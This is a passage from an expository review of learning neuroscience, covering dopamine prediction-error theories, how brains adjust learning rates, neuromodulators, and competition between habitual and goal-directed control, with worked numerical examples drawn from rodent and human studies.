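The recordings fitted this description. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in the speed and angle of their movements did not account for the decline. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger signal, because the noise did not yet predict the movement. Giving the mice more or less water than they expected did not significantly change the signal.

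Greenstreet and colleagues also stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice. This did not change the current choice, but over the session the mice became more likely to choose the same side after the same kind of sound. The stimulation seemed neither pleasant nor unpleasant to them, since they did not seek out or avoid the place where they received it.

In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random. A learner with only reward prediction errors could solve the task, and one with both solved it faster. The mice showed a similar sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect on their choices early in training, and the effects grew consistently only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

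A defender of the standard account can accept nearly all of this. The lower striatum still received a reward prediction error, and the model could not learn without one. Even the 1997 recordings included many dopamine neurons that did not fit the reward formula. Other laboratories have challenged Greenstreet and colleagues more directly. They found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, such as puffs of air, and proposed that it signals errors about threat. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in their own mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. Future experiments will have to test this.

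### Errors about neutral sounds

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, looked for prediction errors unrelated to reward in the nucleus accumbens, the region of the lower striatum where the standard account works best. They also recorded from the dorsomedial striatum, higher up. Rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, six times each per session. No food followed any of the sounds.

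At first all four sounds triggered dopamine release, and the response to each declined with repetition, as one would expect if dopamine signals novelty. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, had already found in mice that new neutral cues trigger dopamine release there and that the response disappears as the cues become familiar. But in Costa and colleagues' rats, the response fell faster and further for B and D, which another sound predicted, than for A and C, which came without warning.

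Two more groups of rats helped separate prediction from familiarity. In one group, the experimenters reversed the order after two and a half sessions, so that B came before A and D before C. The dopamine response to B and D returned at once, although the rats had heard both sounds many times. In the other group, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, but more slowly, over the one to three seconds after the sound began. If the rats had learned only to expect some second sound, the swap should not have raised dopamine. These two groups had only five and six rats, but all three groups showed the same initial pattern.

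Later in the main experiment, Costa and colleagues paired B with food, and dopamine at the same recording sites behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error. So the two kinds of error need not come from separate parts of the striatum.

Defenders of a value-based account can point to models that give dopamine neurons separate channels for different features of a reward, so that a change of flavour can produce an error even when the animal likes both flavours equally. Costa and colleagues answer that these models still concern rewarding events and do not predict errors about sounds that lead to nothing. Defenders could also argue that new sounds have value because they might be informative. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to A and C should then have grown as the rats learned about them, as it does for cues that predict food, but it fell. They concede more to the view that dopamine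 reflects salience, or how much an event stands out. Unexpected sounds do stand out, but this explanation still requires the brain to compute what is unexpected, which is itself a prediction error.

In the last stage of the experiment, after B had come to predict food, the rats went to the food port more during A than during C, so they had apparently worked out that A leads to B and B to food. Unexpectedly, their dopamine responses to A and C were alike, whereas an earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fired more for A. Costa and colleagues suggest that dopamine release in the striatum can differ from the firing of the neurons that supply it. If so, neither measurement alone gives the full teaching signal.

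### Learning backwards from reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, question whether dopamine in the nucleus accumbens carries reward prediction errors at all. The standard learner predicts from a cue how much reward will follow. Jeong and colleagues propose a learner that looks back from a reward to find its cause. Rewards are rarer than cues, so this would spare the animal from predicting what follows every sight and sound.

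Suppose an animal divides an hour and forty minutes into 100 one-minute periods. A tone sounds in 30 of them and food arrives in 10, and the tone sounded in nine of those 10. Looking back, the tone accompanied 90 percent of the rewards but only 30 percent of all periods, so it is a promising candidate for a cause. The animal can then use Bayes' rule to turn this into a forecast:

P(food | tone) = P(tone | food) × P(food) / P(tone) = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.3

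In the full model, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining, either because it matters in itself, as food does, or because the animal has learned that it causes something that matters. Jeong and colleagues show that the model reproduces many classic results, including blocking, so those results do not distinguish between the two theories.

They therefore ran eleven tests in mice for which the theories make different predictions. In the simplest test, mice with no experience of the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals reward prediction errors, the response should be largest at the start, when the sugar is most surprising, and then fall slightly. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn to like sugar.

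In another test, a brief sound always led to sugar three seconds later, but a second sound sometimes came during the wait. A standard temporal-difference learner, which compares successive predictions through the term γV(next), produces a negative prediction error at the second sound, because that sound seems to restart the wait. But dopamine rose at the second sound, though less than usual.

In a further test, researchers trained mice on a sequence of two cues followed by a sugar reward, while suppressing dopamine from the second cue until the reward. The standard model predicts that these mice would not learn, but all of them did. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a later paper from the retrospective side, reports that the time between rewards affects how fast mice learn.

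The defenders mainly reply that the predictions of temporal-difference learning depend on how an animal divides its experience into situations, or states, because the model assigns a value to each state. In one of Jeong and colleagues' tests, sugar still followed every cue, but the dopamine response to the cue fell when extra sugar also arrived between trials. This counts against the standard model only if the model leaves out the time between trials. If waiting between trials also has a value, the extra sugar raises it, and the error when the cue appears, V(cue) − V(waiting), gets smaller. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every possible choice of states, but they object that a theory cannot fail a test if its states can be chosen afterwards. The objection is fair, though theorists could meet it by fixing the states in advance.

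Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the theories on this point. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends the retrospective model, describes their result. Extra rewards weakened the response to the original cue more when they arrived unannounced than when a different cue preceded them. Forward prediction explains this easily, because announced rewards raise the value of waiting less. On the retrospective account, the mice may have treated the two cues as partly the same, so that rewards after the second cue helped preserve the association with the first. That is possible, but it gives the retrospective theory some of the flexibility that Jeong and colleagues criticized in forward prediction.

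Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, and they say it is clearest in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens. They think some exceptions need only small adjustments to the standard model. For example, dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the model can accommodate if value climbs steeply enough near the goal. They doubt that any adjustment will account for learning without reward, and they expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it. Costa was the first author of the study of neutral sounds, so the forecast comes from a participant in this research, but it matches the evidence on where the simple theory fails.

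### What the learning rule would maximize

If dopamine carries several kinds of error, the brain's learning rule does not clearly maximize any single quantity. Reward prediction errors alone would have a fairly simple connection to reward, because they make an animal's value estimates more accurate, and an animal that chooses by accurate estimates will usually collect more reward. Action prediction errors shrink as behaviour becomes regular, whether the habit is useful or pointless. Errors about neutral sounds shrink as the animal gets better at predicting sounds, even if it never uses the knowledge. Jeong and colleagues' learner builds a map of causes, and it needs a further process to choose actions using the map.

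None of these experiments measured how much an error about water counts relative to an error about a sound, so they don't show that the brain minimizes the total of all its errors. An animal could also keep that total low by staying somewhere dull and predictable while it grew thirsty.

A better argument for a single goal is that every signal serves reward in the long run. Greenstreet and colleagues' mice mostly stored habits they had first learned through reward, and a rat that knows which sounds go together can find food sooner when one of them starts to predict it. This may explain why natural selection kept these ways of learning. But a habit strengthened by repetition can outlast the reward that started it, and the mouse then learns different things from the action prediction error and the reward prediction error.

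## How the brain adjusts its own learning rates

The examples so far have kept the learning rate α fixed, but no fixed rate suits both a stable world and a changing one. Suppose the rewards from an action scatter around their true average with a variance of 4. If the average never changes, a learner's estimate keeps fluctuating with a variance of about 1.33 when α is 0.5, but only 0.21 when α is 0.1. If the average jumps, the estimate covers half the distance to the new average after one outcome when α is 0.5, but takes seven outcomes when α is 0.1.

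The best rate depends on how unsure the learner is about the average and how noisy single outcomes are. When both uncertainties follow bell curves, it is:

α = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance measures the learner's uncertainty about the average before the next outcome. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the best learning rate α is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the learner suspects that the average has changed, it should trust its old estimate less, so the prior variance might rise to 4. The best rate is then 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

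Each outcome also removes a fraction α of the prior variance. In a perfectly stable world, the rate therefore falls from 1/5 to 1/6, then 1/7, towards zero. If the average drifts, each trial also adds variance. Adding 0.2 per trial keeps the rate at 0.2, and adding 2 keeps it at 0.5.

*Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* calls noise in the outcomes stochasticity and change in the underlying values volatility. An animal should learn more slowly when stochasticity is higher and faster when volatility is higher. But it observes only outcomes, and a spout that gives no water could be a sign of either.

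### Betting on blue or green

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people adjust their learning rates to volatility. Eighteen people repeatedly bet on a blue or a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80 percent blue and 80 percent green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. The screen showed how much each colour would pay if correct, and these amounts varied at random, so people often sensibly bet on the less likely colour.

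People gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. Behrens and colleagues compared people with an ideal learner, a model that estimates the odds, the volatility, and how much the volatility itself might change. After the stable phase, the model treated a few surprising outcomes as possibly due to chance. After the odds had reversed, it assigned a higher probability to further reversals. It predicted people's choices better than models with learning rates fitted to each person, although it had no adjustable learning rate.

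Later experiments also found that people learn faster when volatility is higher. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average learning rate was 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. General alertness probably doesn't explain this, because *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments* found that people can learn faster from wins than from losses when only the wins are volatile, and faster from losses when only the losses are. But according to *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, volatility also changes how much weight people give to the probability of a reward relative to its size, and a fitted learning rate may partly reflect that change.

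Behrens and colleagues also scanned the brains of 18 people during a shorter version of the task. While people were looking at an outcome, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the ideal learner's estimate of volatility. People with a stronger effect there had higher average learning rates. The scans alone cannot show that this region sets the learning rate, and the change in learning rate fell short of statistical significance in the scanner, where there were fewer trials. In earlier experiments, macaques with damage to part of this region used only the latest outcome to guide each choice, so the region seems to matter for weighing a longer history.

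### A chemical for each parameter

If the anterior cingulate cortex estimates volatility, something still has to change the learning rate at synapses elsewhere. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate of the choice behaviors of rats* points out that this region connects to the brain areas that supply noradrenaline and acetylcholine. These neuromodulators are natural candidates for changing the rate because they reach many synapses at once.

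In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed, in *Metalearning and neuromodulation*, that each of four neuromodulators controls one quantity in the standard reinforcement-learning formulas:

| Neuromodulator | Quantity in Doya's scheme | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error | δ |
| Serotonin | How much later rewards count | γ |
| Noradrenaline | How strictly the animal chooses the better option | β |
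| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | α |

The scheme made testable predictions, but the neat matching has not held up well. Dopamine carries errors unrelated to reward as well as reward prediction errors. Serotonin does affect patience, as Doya's scheme implies, but the effect depends on how likely the reward is. In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons on patience* (2018), which Doya co-wrote, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues activated serotonin neurons in mice waiting for food. The mice waited longer when food came on 75 percent of trials, but not when it came on 50 or 25 percent. If serotonin simply raised γ, it should raise the value of waiting by the same proportion in all three cases.

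Some evidence supports the other two assignments in Doya's scheme. The rat paper cites findings that acetylcholine promotes plasticity in the cortex, and that the activity of noradrenaline neurons differs between exploring and sticking with a good option. But these findings also fit theories that give the two chemicals different roles from the ones Doya proposed.

In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, the unreliability an animal already knows about, and that noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the situation seems to have changed. A mouse that knows a spout gives a reward 60 percent of the time should expect some licks to go unrewarded, but ten unrewarded licks in a row are a reason to suspect a change. The more unreliability an animal expects, the stronger the evidence it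 should need before abandoning its current beliefs.

A 2016 drug experiment by Louise Marshall and colleagues broadly supported this division of labour. According to *Three Brain Chemicals Affect How We Handle Uncertainty* (Neuroscience News), they concluded that noradrenaline influences learning after unexpected changes, while acetylcholine affects whether people attribute a surprise to chance or to a change of context. But noradrenaline neurons also respond briefly to familiar stimuli in well-learned tasks, when nothing about the situation has changed. Dayan and Yu extended their theory to cover these brief responses in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*. Research on serotonin has since cast doubt on whether acetylcholine and noradrenaline handle uncertainty alone.

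### Serotonin and surprising failures

In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2020) trained 48 mice on a task with two spouts whose chances of giving water changed independently. The figures here come from this preprint, but the version published in 2022 reports the same main findings.

Sometimes a spout that had given a reward 90 percent of the time dropped to 10 percent while the other rose from 10 to 90. In other cases the first spout had given a reward only 50 percent of the time before the drop. The mice left the 90 percent spout sooner than the 50 percent one. With a fixed learning rate, they should tend to take longer to leave it, because their estimate of its value has further to fall.

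Grossman and colleagues explain this with a model that keeps a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, written ε. This is the expected uncertainty. In simplified form, the unexpected uncertainty after an outcome is:

υ = |δ| − ε

Suppose a mouse has learned that a spout gives water 90 percent of the time. The error has a size of 0.1 after water and 0.9 after a dry lick, so ε settles at the average, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The error after a dry lick exceeds this by 0.72. If the spout gives water 50 percent of the time, every error has a size of 0.5, so ε is 0.5 and a dry lick is no more surprising than usual. In the full model, υ builds up over several trials and raises the learning rate for outcomes worse than expected. The mice's choices provided no evidence that the rate varied for outcomes better than expected.

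Grossman and colleagues then recorded 66 serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, from four mice. In 35 of these neurons, firing between trials varied with expected uncertainty, rising with it in some and falling in others. Brief changes in firing after each outcome varied with unexpected uncertainty. In another three mice, a drug that suppressed the serotonin neurons changed how the mice adapted to the two kinds of drop, as the model predicted for a learner that could no longer adjust its learning rate. The drug had no such effect in four control mice, whose neurons lacked the receptor for it.

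The recordings come from only three mice, and they have another interpretation. In *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, Harkin, Grossman and colleagues, including Cohen, argue that serotonin neurons signal how much reward is to come. Value and expected uncertainty are hard to separate in the spout task, because a spout that gives reward 90 percent of the time is both more valuable and more predictable than one that gives it 50 percent of the time. When Grossman and colleagues used a task with a single spout and no choice, 28 of 41 serotonin neurons followed expected uncertainty even though the mice's behaviour showed no clear sign of a changing learning rate. The brain can apparently track uncertainty without using it to adjust the measured behaviour.

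Experiments that change serotonin activity are therefore better evidence that serotonin plays a role in learning. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards apparent after long intertrial intervals* reports that stimulating serotonin neurons made mice learn faster from the outcomes of their choices, but only after long gaps between trials. Grossman and colleagues suggest that after short gaps the mice were already learning as fast as they could, by repeating a rewarded choice and switching after an unrewarded one.

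### Dopamine as a learning rate

The update formula multiplies the learning rate α by the error δ, so halving either has the same effect. Dopamine could therefore affect the speed of learning even if it signals errors. In *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues, 2017), 63 people predicted sums of money that varied by a small, medium or large amount. In the placebo group, brain responses to an error of a given size were weaker when the sums varied more. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor reduced this adjustment and made people's predictions less accurate, though the loss of accuracy did not depend on how much the sums varied.

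*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) argues that brief dopamine signals set the learning rate instead of carrying the error that drives learning. Mesolimbic dopamine is the dopamine that midbrain neurons send to the lower striatum. In the experiment, mice heard a tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended, whatever they did. With practice they collected the water faster, partly by licking before it arrived. Coddington and colleagues think the mice improved this behaviour directly, without first learning a value for the tone. On this view, the relevant error is a performance error, which depends on whether the mouse collected the water sooner or later than expected.

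An early clue came from nine mice whose dopamine responses to water differed in size at the start of training. Hundreds of trials later, the mice with larger initial responses were licking less in preparation for the water and collecting it more slowly than the others. If dopamine reinforced whatever led to the water, those mice should have learned more.

Coddington and colleagues then ran a sharper test in which they stimulated dopamine neurons as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. One group of mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance, and another only when they had not. A reinforcement signal should increase early licking in the first group, while a learning-rate signal should reduce it. This is because a mouse that has already licked in advance is about as well prepared as it can be, so when its performance differs from what it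 expected, the difference is usually for the worse. Learning more from those trials weakens the preparation. On trials without early licking, the surprises are mostly good, so learning more from them should strengthen the preparation.

The results matched the learning-rate account. Mice stimulated after early licking ended up doing less early licking than mice stimulated when they had not licked. However, the groups had only five and six mice, and Coddington and colleagues had to infer the performance errors from behaviour. Under their account, a signal other than dopamine would have to carry those errors.

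Much stronger and longer stimulation reversed the effect, so that stimulating after early licking made early licking increase. At that strength, dopamine acted like an error signal as well as a learning rate. This complicates older evidence for the prediction-error account, because many laboratories use strong stimulation. For example, Steinberg and colleagues' laser stayed on for a second, while the natural bursts in Coddington and colleagues' task lasted at most a fifth of a second. Steinberg and colleagues' rats may therefore have learned about the redundant light through an effect that natural dopamine signals do not have.

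### Fewer rewards, the same learning

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found a change in learning rate that involves no uncertainty about the reward. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and always received sugar water soon afterwards. One group had 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, and another had six, about 600 seconds apart. The experimenters counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick reliably after the tone.

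| Time between trials | Average trials needed to learn | Approximate waiting time in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

The last column is the product of the first two. Removing nine trials out of ten made no detectable difference to how long the mice took to learn, because they learned about ten times as much from each remaining trial. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 trials with the shorter wait and four with the longer one. The pattern did not hold when the wait was an hour, since those mice should have needed 1.3 trials but took 3.6.

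Burke and colleagues propose that the amount an animal learns from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one. To separate the effect of the time between rewards from that of the time between tones, they kept the tones 60 seconds apart but gave sugar after only half of them. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards, about half as many as before, and roughly the same number of tones.

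Experiments with other groups of mice ruled out simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice given 50, so neither fullness nor a night's sleep between small batches was responsible. Keeping the six-trial mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up their learning. Extra tones during a ten-minute wait did not slow learning, and unannounced drops of chocolate milk slowed it only slightly.

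Trial-by-trial models assume that each pairing of tone and sugar produces learning, so they predict that more pairings in an hour produce more of it. A temporal-difference model can make spaced trials somewhat more effective if waiting also has a value, but Burke and colleagues found no version that kept total learning time constant. Scaling the model's learning rate by hand produced an approximate fit. In the retrospective model, the rule follows from the model's structure. The model continuously updates its count of how often tones and sugar occur, but it updates the link between them only when sugar arrives. For both to reflect the same stretch of the past, each update to the link must count for more when rewards are rare.

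Defenders of trial-based learning could reply that the brain replays earlier trials during the wait, so a mouse given few trials can still learn from many replays. Burke and colleagues answer that the extra tones should then have competed for replay and slowed learning, but learning did not slow. They accept that replay favouring rewarded events could work, but it would closely resemble retrospective learning. One of them, Jeong, was also first author of the original paper on the retrospective model, so a test by an independent laboratory would be valuable. The rule may also apply only to simple associations. Burke and colleagues suspect that repetition matters more for skills that demand fine distinctions or precise movements.

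The optimal gain does not easily explain the rule either. If the world drifts at a steady pace, a wait ten times as long adds ten times as much variance. With a noise variance of 4, raising the drift variance per trial from 0.02 to 0.2 raises the settled learning rate from about 0.07 to 0.2, a threefold increase instead of a tenfold one. This comparison is rough because the learning rate for a new association has not yet settled, but it suggests that volatility and spacing may affect learning through different mechanisms.

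### An inherited control or a learned one

Grossman and colleagues call the adjustment of learning rates meta-learning. But a brain could adjust its learning rate by an inherited rule, just as a thermostat adjusts the heating without learning anything about heating. The brain would be learning how to learn only if experience changed the rule itself, so that the same series of outcomes came to affect the rate differently.

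The spacing rule looks inherited. Burke and colleagues' mice had no earlier training with the reward, and those on the ten-minute schedule learned within about nine trials, so they had little opportunity to work out how much to learn from each widely spaced reward. But they were adults that had been eating and drinking for months, so the experiment does not rule out that they learned the rule earlier in life.

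The evidence on volatility is more mixed. Behrens and colleagues cite a finding that how readily rats detect changes in reward depends on how much change they have experienced before. Hattori and colleagues' mice took weeks to settle on how much weight to give their last few licks. Both results show that experience affects the weight of new outcomes, but an inherited mechanism could produce them by slowly estimating how changeable the surroundings are. The ideal learner in the colour task made such estimates with fixed formulas. However, an adjustable rate doesn't have to be inherited, since simulated networks can acquire one through training.

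A better experiment would include problems where the usual rule is wrong. One group of young animals could grow up with many problems where a large surprise is always a one-off and a run of small surprises means that the odds have changed. A second group would get problems with the opposite pattern. Both groups would then face the same new problem, with new cues and identical outcomes. If the rule is inherited and fixed, the first group should keep overreacting to large surprises, however many problems it has met. If the animals have learned how to learn, the first group should discount a large surprise on the new problem and the second should respond to it strongly, before either has had time to discover which pattern the problem follows.

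## Competing learning systems within one brain

A rat that presses a lever for food may know that pressing produces food, or it may only have acquired a tendency to press when it sees the lever. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. The two look the same as long as the rat wants the food, so experimenters tell them apart by making the food unpleasant.

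### Pressing for food the rat would refuse

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. They created these aversions by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they ate, which made them ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

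The test has to run without food, because pellets could punish pressing directly and weaken even a habit. Without them, the rat has never experienced pressing lead to anything bad. It pressed and got good food, and later it ate and got ill. The stored value of pressing, V, should still be high, because the update rule changes an action's value only when the animal performs it. A rat that presses less must have combined two facts, that pressing gives this food and that this food is now bad.

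Adams later found that long training removes the effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that many later experiments repeated his finding that moderately trained rats press less for a devalued food, while overtrained rats keep pressing. The overtrained rats may still have learned that the food is bad. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing at the usual rate but made fewer visits to the tray where the food used to arrive.

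Theorists usually model this distinction as two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free control chooses by stored values of past actions, while model-based control works out what each action would lead to. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes the trade-off between them. Looking up a stored value takes little computation, but when an action's consequences change, the value stays out of date until the animal experiences the new ones. Planning takes more computation but adapts at once.

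Overtraining does not reliably produce habits, however. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some. But in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats lost their sensitivity to the reward's value within a few sessions when the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. A clear cue may matter more than the number of presses. The evidence for a single habit process in people is weaker still. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six tasks meant to measure habits and found that people's scores on them were mostly unrelated.

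### A lucky accident in the two-step task

Devaluation tests each animal with only one change in value. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that tests for planning on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen 30 percent of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options that may pay money. Their chances of paying drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so the person always has something to learn.

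Suppose the better option on each screen has a value of 0.5 and the other a value of 0.25. The person chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, takes the better option there and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, that option's value rises to 0.75.

A simple model-free learner strengthens whatever came before the reward. It chose A and won, so V(A) also rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while V(B) stays at 0.5, and it will tend to choose A again. A model-based learner works forward from the screens:

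V(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

V(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It will tend to switch to B, because B is the more likely route to the blue screen, where the good option is. In general, its preference for A over B is 0.4 times the difference between the best pink value and the best blue value, so only the location of the money matters. The same starting values give these predictions for all four possible outcomes of choosing A:

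| Transition and outcome | V(A) − V(B), model-free | V(A) − V(B), model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Common, reward | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Common, no reward | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Rare, reward | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Rare, no reward | −0.25 | +0.10 |

Daw and colleagues scanned the brains of 17 people as they each did 201 trials. They had told the participants how the task worked, but not which symbol went with which screen. Participants were more likely to repeat their first choice after a reward, as a model-free learner would. But this effect depended strongly on whether the transition had been common or rare, which it would not in a purely model-free learner. The effect of reward was reliable in 14 people and the dependence on the transition in 10. Seven people showed both.

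Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that adds the two kinds of value, with median weights of 61 percent for model-free values and 39 percent for model-based ones. The weighted sum is 0.61 × 0.25 − 0.39 × 0.10 = +0.11 after the lucky accident and +0.19 after a common transition and a reward. A typical person would therefore stay with A in both cases, but less firmly after the accident.

The proportions may not hold for other tasks. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan. The model-free share also depends on how credit passes back to the first choice. In the learning rule in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, the first choice can receive only a fraction of the final error. The median fraction in Daw and colleagues' experiment was 0.57, which would raise V(A) to 0.64 instead of 0.75.

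In the scans, the prediction error in the lower striatum reflected both model-free and model-based values, with more of the model-based kind in people whose choices showed more planning. This surprised Daw and colleagues, who expected it to reflect model-free values alone because researchers most often link this signal to model-free learning. They suggest that plans may help train the model-free system, so that an animal can later do without planning what it once had to work out. The scanner measures blood oxygen, so these signals may not come from dopamine. People's choices also don't prove that the brain has two separately built systems, since model-free training can produce model-based behaviour in a network.

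### Deciding which system to trust

A brain with two sets of values needs a way to settle disagreements between them. In 2005 Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that each system tracks how uncertain its values are, and that the less uncertain system controls behaviour. Early in training the planning system's values are less uncertain, because it can apply each new fact everywhere at once, while the habit system's stored values have to spread backwards from the reward over many trials. Later the stored values become precise, but planning still introduces some error at every step, however much the animal has practised, so control passes to habit.

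The theory also explains why the rats visited the food tray less often but kept pressing the lever. Visiting the tray is one step from the food and pressing the lever is two, so planning is more accurate for tray visits and should control them for longer.

An action may also survive devaluation without being a habit, because the animal has not yet updated its goal. In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues, sixteen thirsty rats performed two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Eight were injected with lithium chloride straight after their only session with sugar, and the other eight six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, in a test without sugar, the first eight performed less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first, as if the first were a habit. In another experiment,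 however, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness also performed less of the first action. They had apparently needed to taste the sugar again to learn that they now disliked it.

In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty looked for the arbitration in human brains. In their model, the planner's reliability depends on how well it predicts the next situation, and the model-free system's reliability depends on its reward prediction errors. Activity in two frontal regions, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, varied with both reliabilities and with the comparison between them. When the planner had more control, the link between these regions and areas that carry model-free values became more negative. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that the arbitrator works by inhibiting the model-free system. Their scans show only correlations,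 so the two regions might reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain. In either case, the arbitrator doesn't need goals of its own, because it only has to compare two reliabilities.

Some researchers doubt that the two systems compete. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that they collaborate, with goal-directed evaluation selecting whole sequences of actions that then run as habits. A person may decide to make tea and then fill the kettle without evaluating each movement. If they find out halfway through that the milk is off, they may well continue the routine for a few steps, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever.

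### Learning without stored rewards

Anne Collins and Michael Frank raised a different problem in 2012. Someone who remembers that the left key was correct a moment ago does not need a slowly built value for it. Their task separates this use of working memory from slower learning. People see pictures one at a time and learn which of three keys goes with each, and the number of pictures varies between blocks, usually from two to six. Working memory holds only a few items for a short time, so it should contribute less when there are more pictures, while an ordinary reward learner should be unaffected. People learned almost at once with two pictures and gradually with six. Collins and Frank concluded that people use both working memory and reinforcement learning.

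Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, now doubts the reinforcement-learning part. She reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people in total and concentrated on their mistakes. Suppose key 2 is correct for a triangle and a person presses key 1. Starting from a value of 0.33 for each key, a reward learner with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers key 1 to 0.30, so if the person errs again, key 3 becomes the more likely mistake. A habit that ignores outcomes works the other way. It strengthens any action the person takes:

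H ← H + α(1 − H)

Here H, the strength of the link between the triangle and the key, rises from 0.33 to 0.40 even though the key was wrong.

In blocks with few pictures, people avoided their earlier mistakes. In blocks with six, this avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets that had them. In two datasets, people's late mistakes in large blocks tended to be ones they had already made more often. Models that combined working memory with a reward learner could not reproduce this, even when the reward learner ignored bad outcomes completely. The best model combined working memory with the outcome-blind habit. It was also the best model in a version of the task with unreliable feedback, where averaging over several rewards would have helped.

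On its own, such a habit performed at chance in Collins's simulations. But when working memory guides enough of the choices, the person usually presses the right key, and the habit learns to repeat that choice. Together, the two look very much like a system that learns from reward. The habit's rule has the same form, 1 − H, as the action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the mouse striatum. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* draws a similar connection between habits and that signal.

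Collins's results make some of the older evidence harder to interpret. She warns that working memory can look like a high learning rate, and the median learning rates in Daw and colleagues' two-step task were high, at 0.54 and 0.42. Some of their 61 percent may therefore reflect memory of the last trial. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* also supports her. In its analysis of people choosing repeatedly among four options, the value of the chosen option was best described as the latest reward, with no gradual averaging.

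Collins shows that smoothly improving choices are poor evidence for a learner that stores rewards, but her results do not rule out reinforcement learning in the brain. She accepts that a model with all three processes can reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fits less well, and that reward learning may contribute more in other tasks. Her experiments used quick choices among keys, while the stimulation experiments with rats and mice changed dopamine directly.

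### When the planner has too little memory

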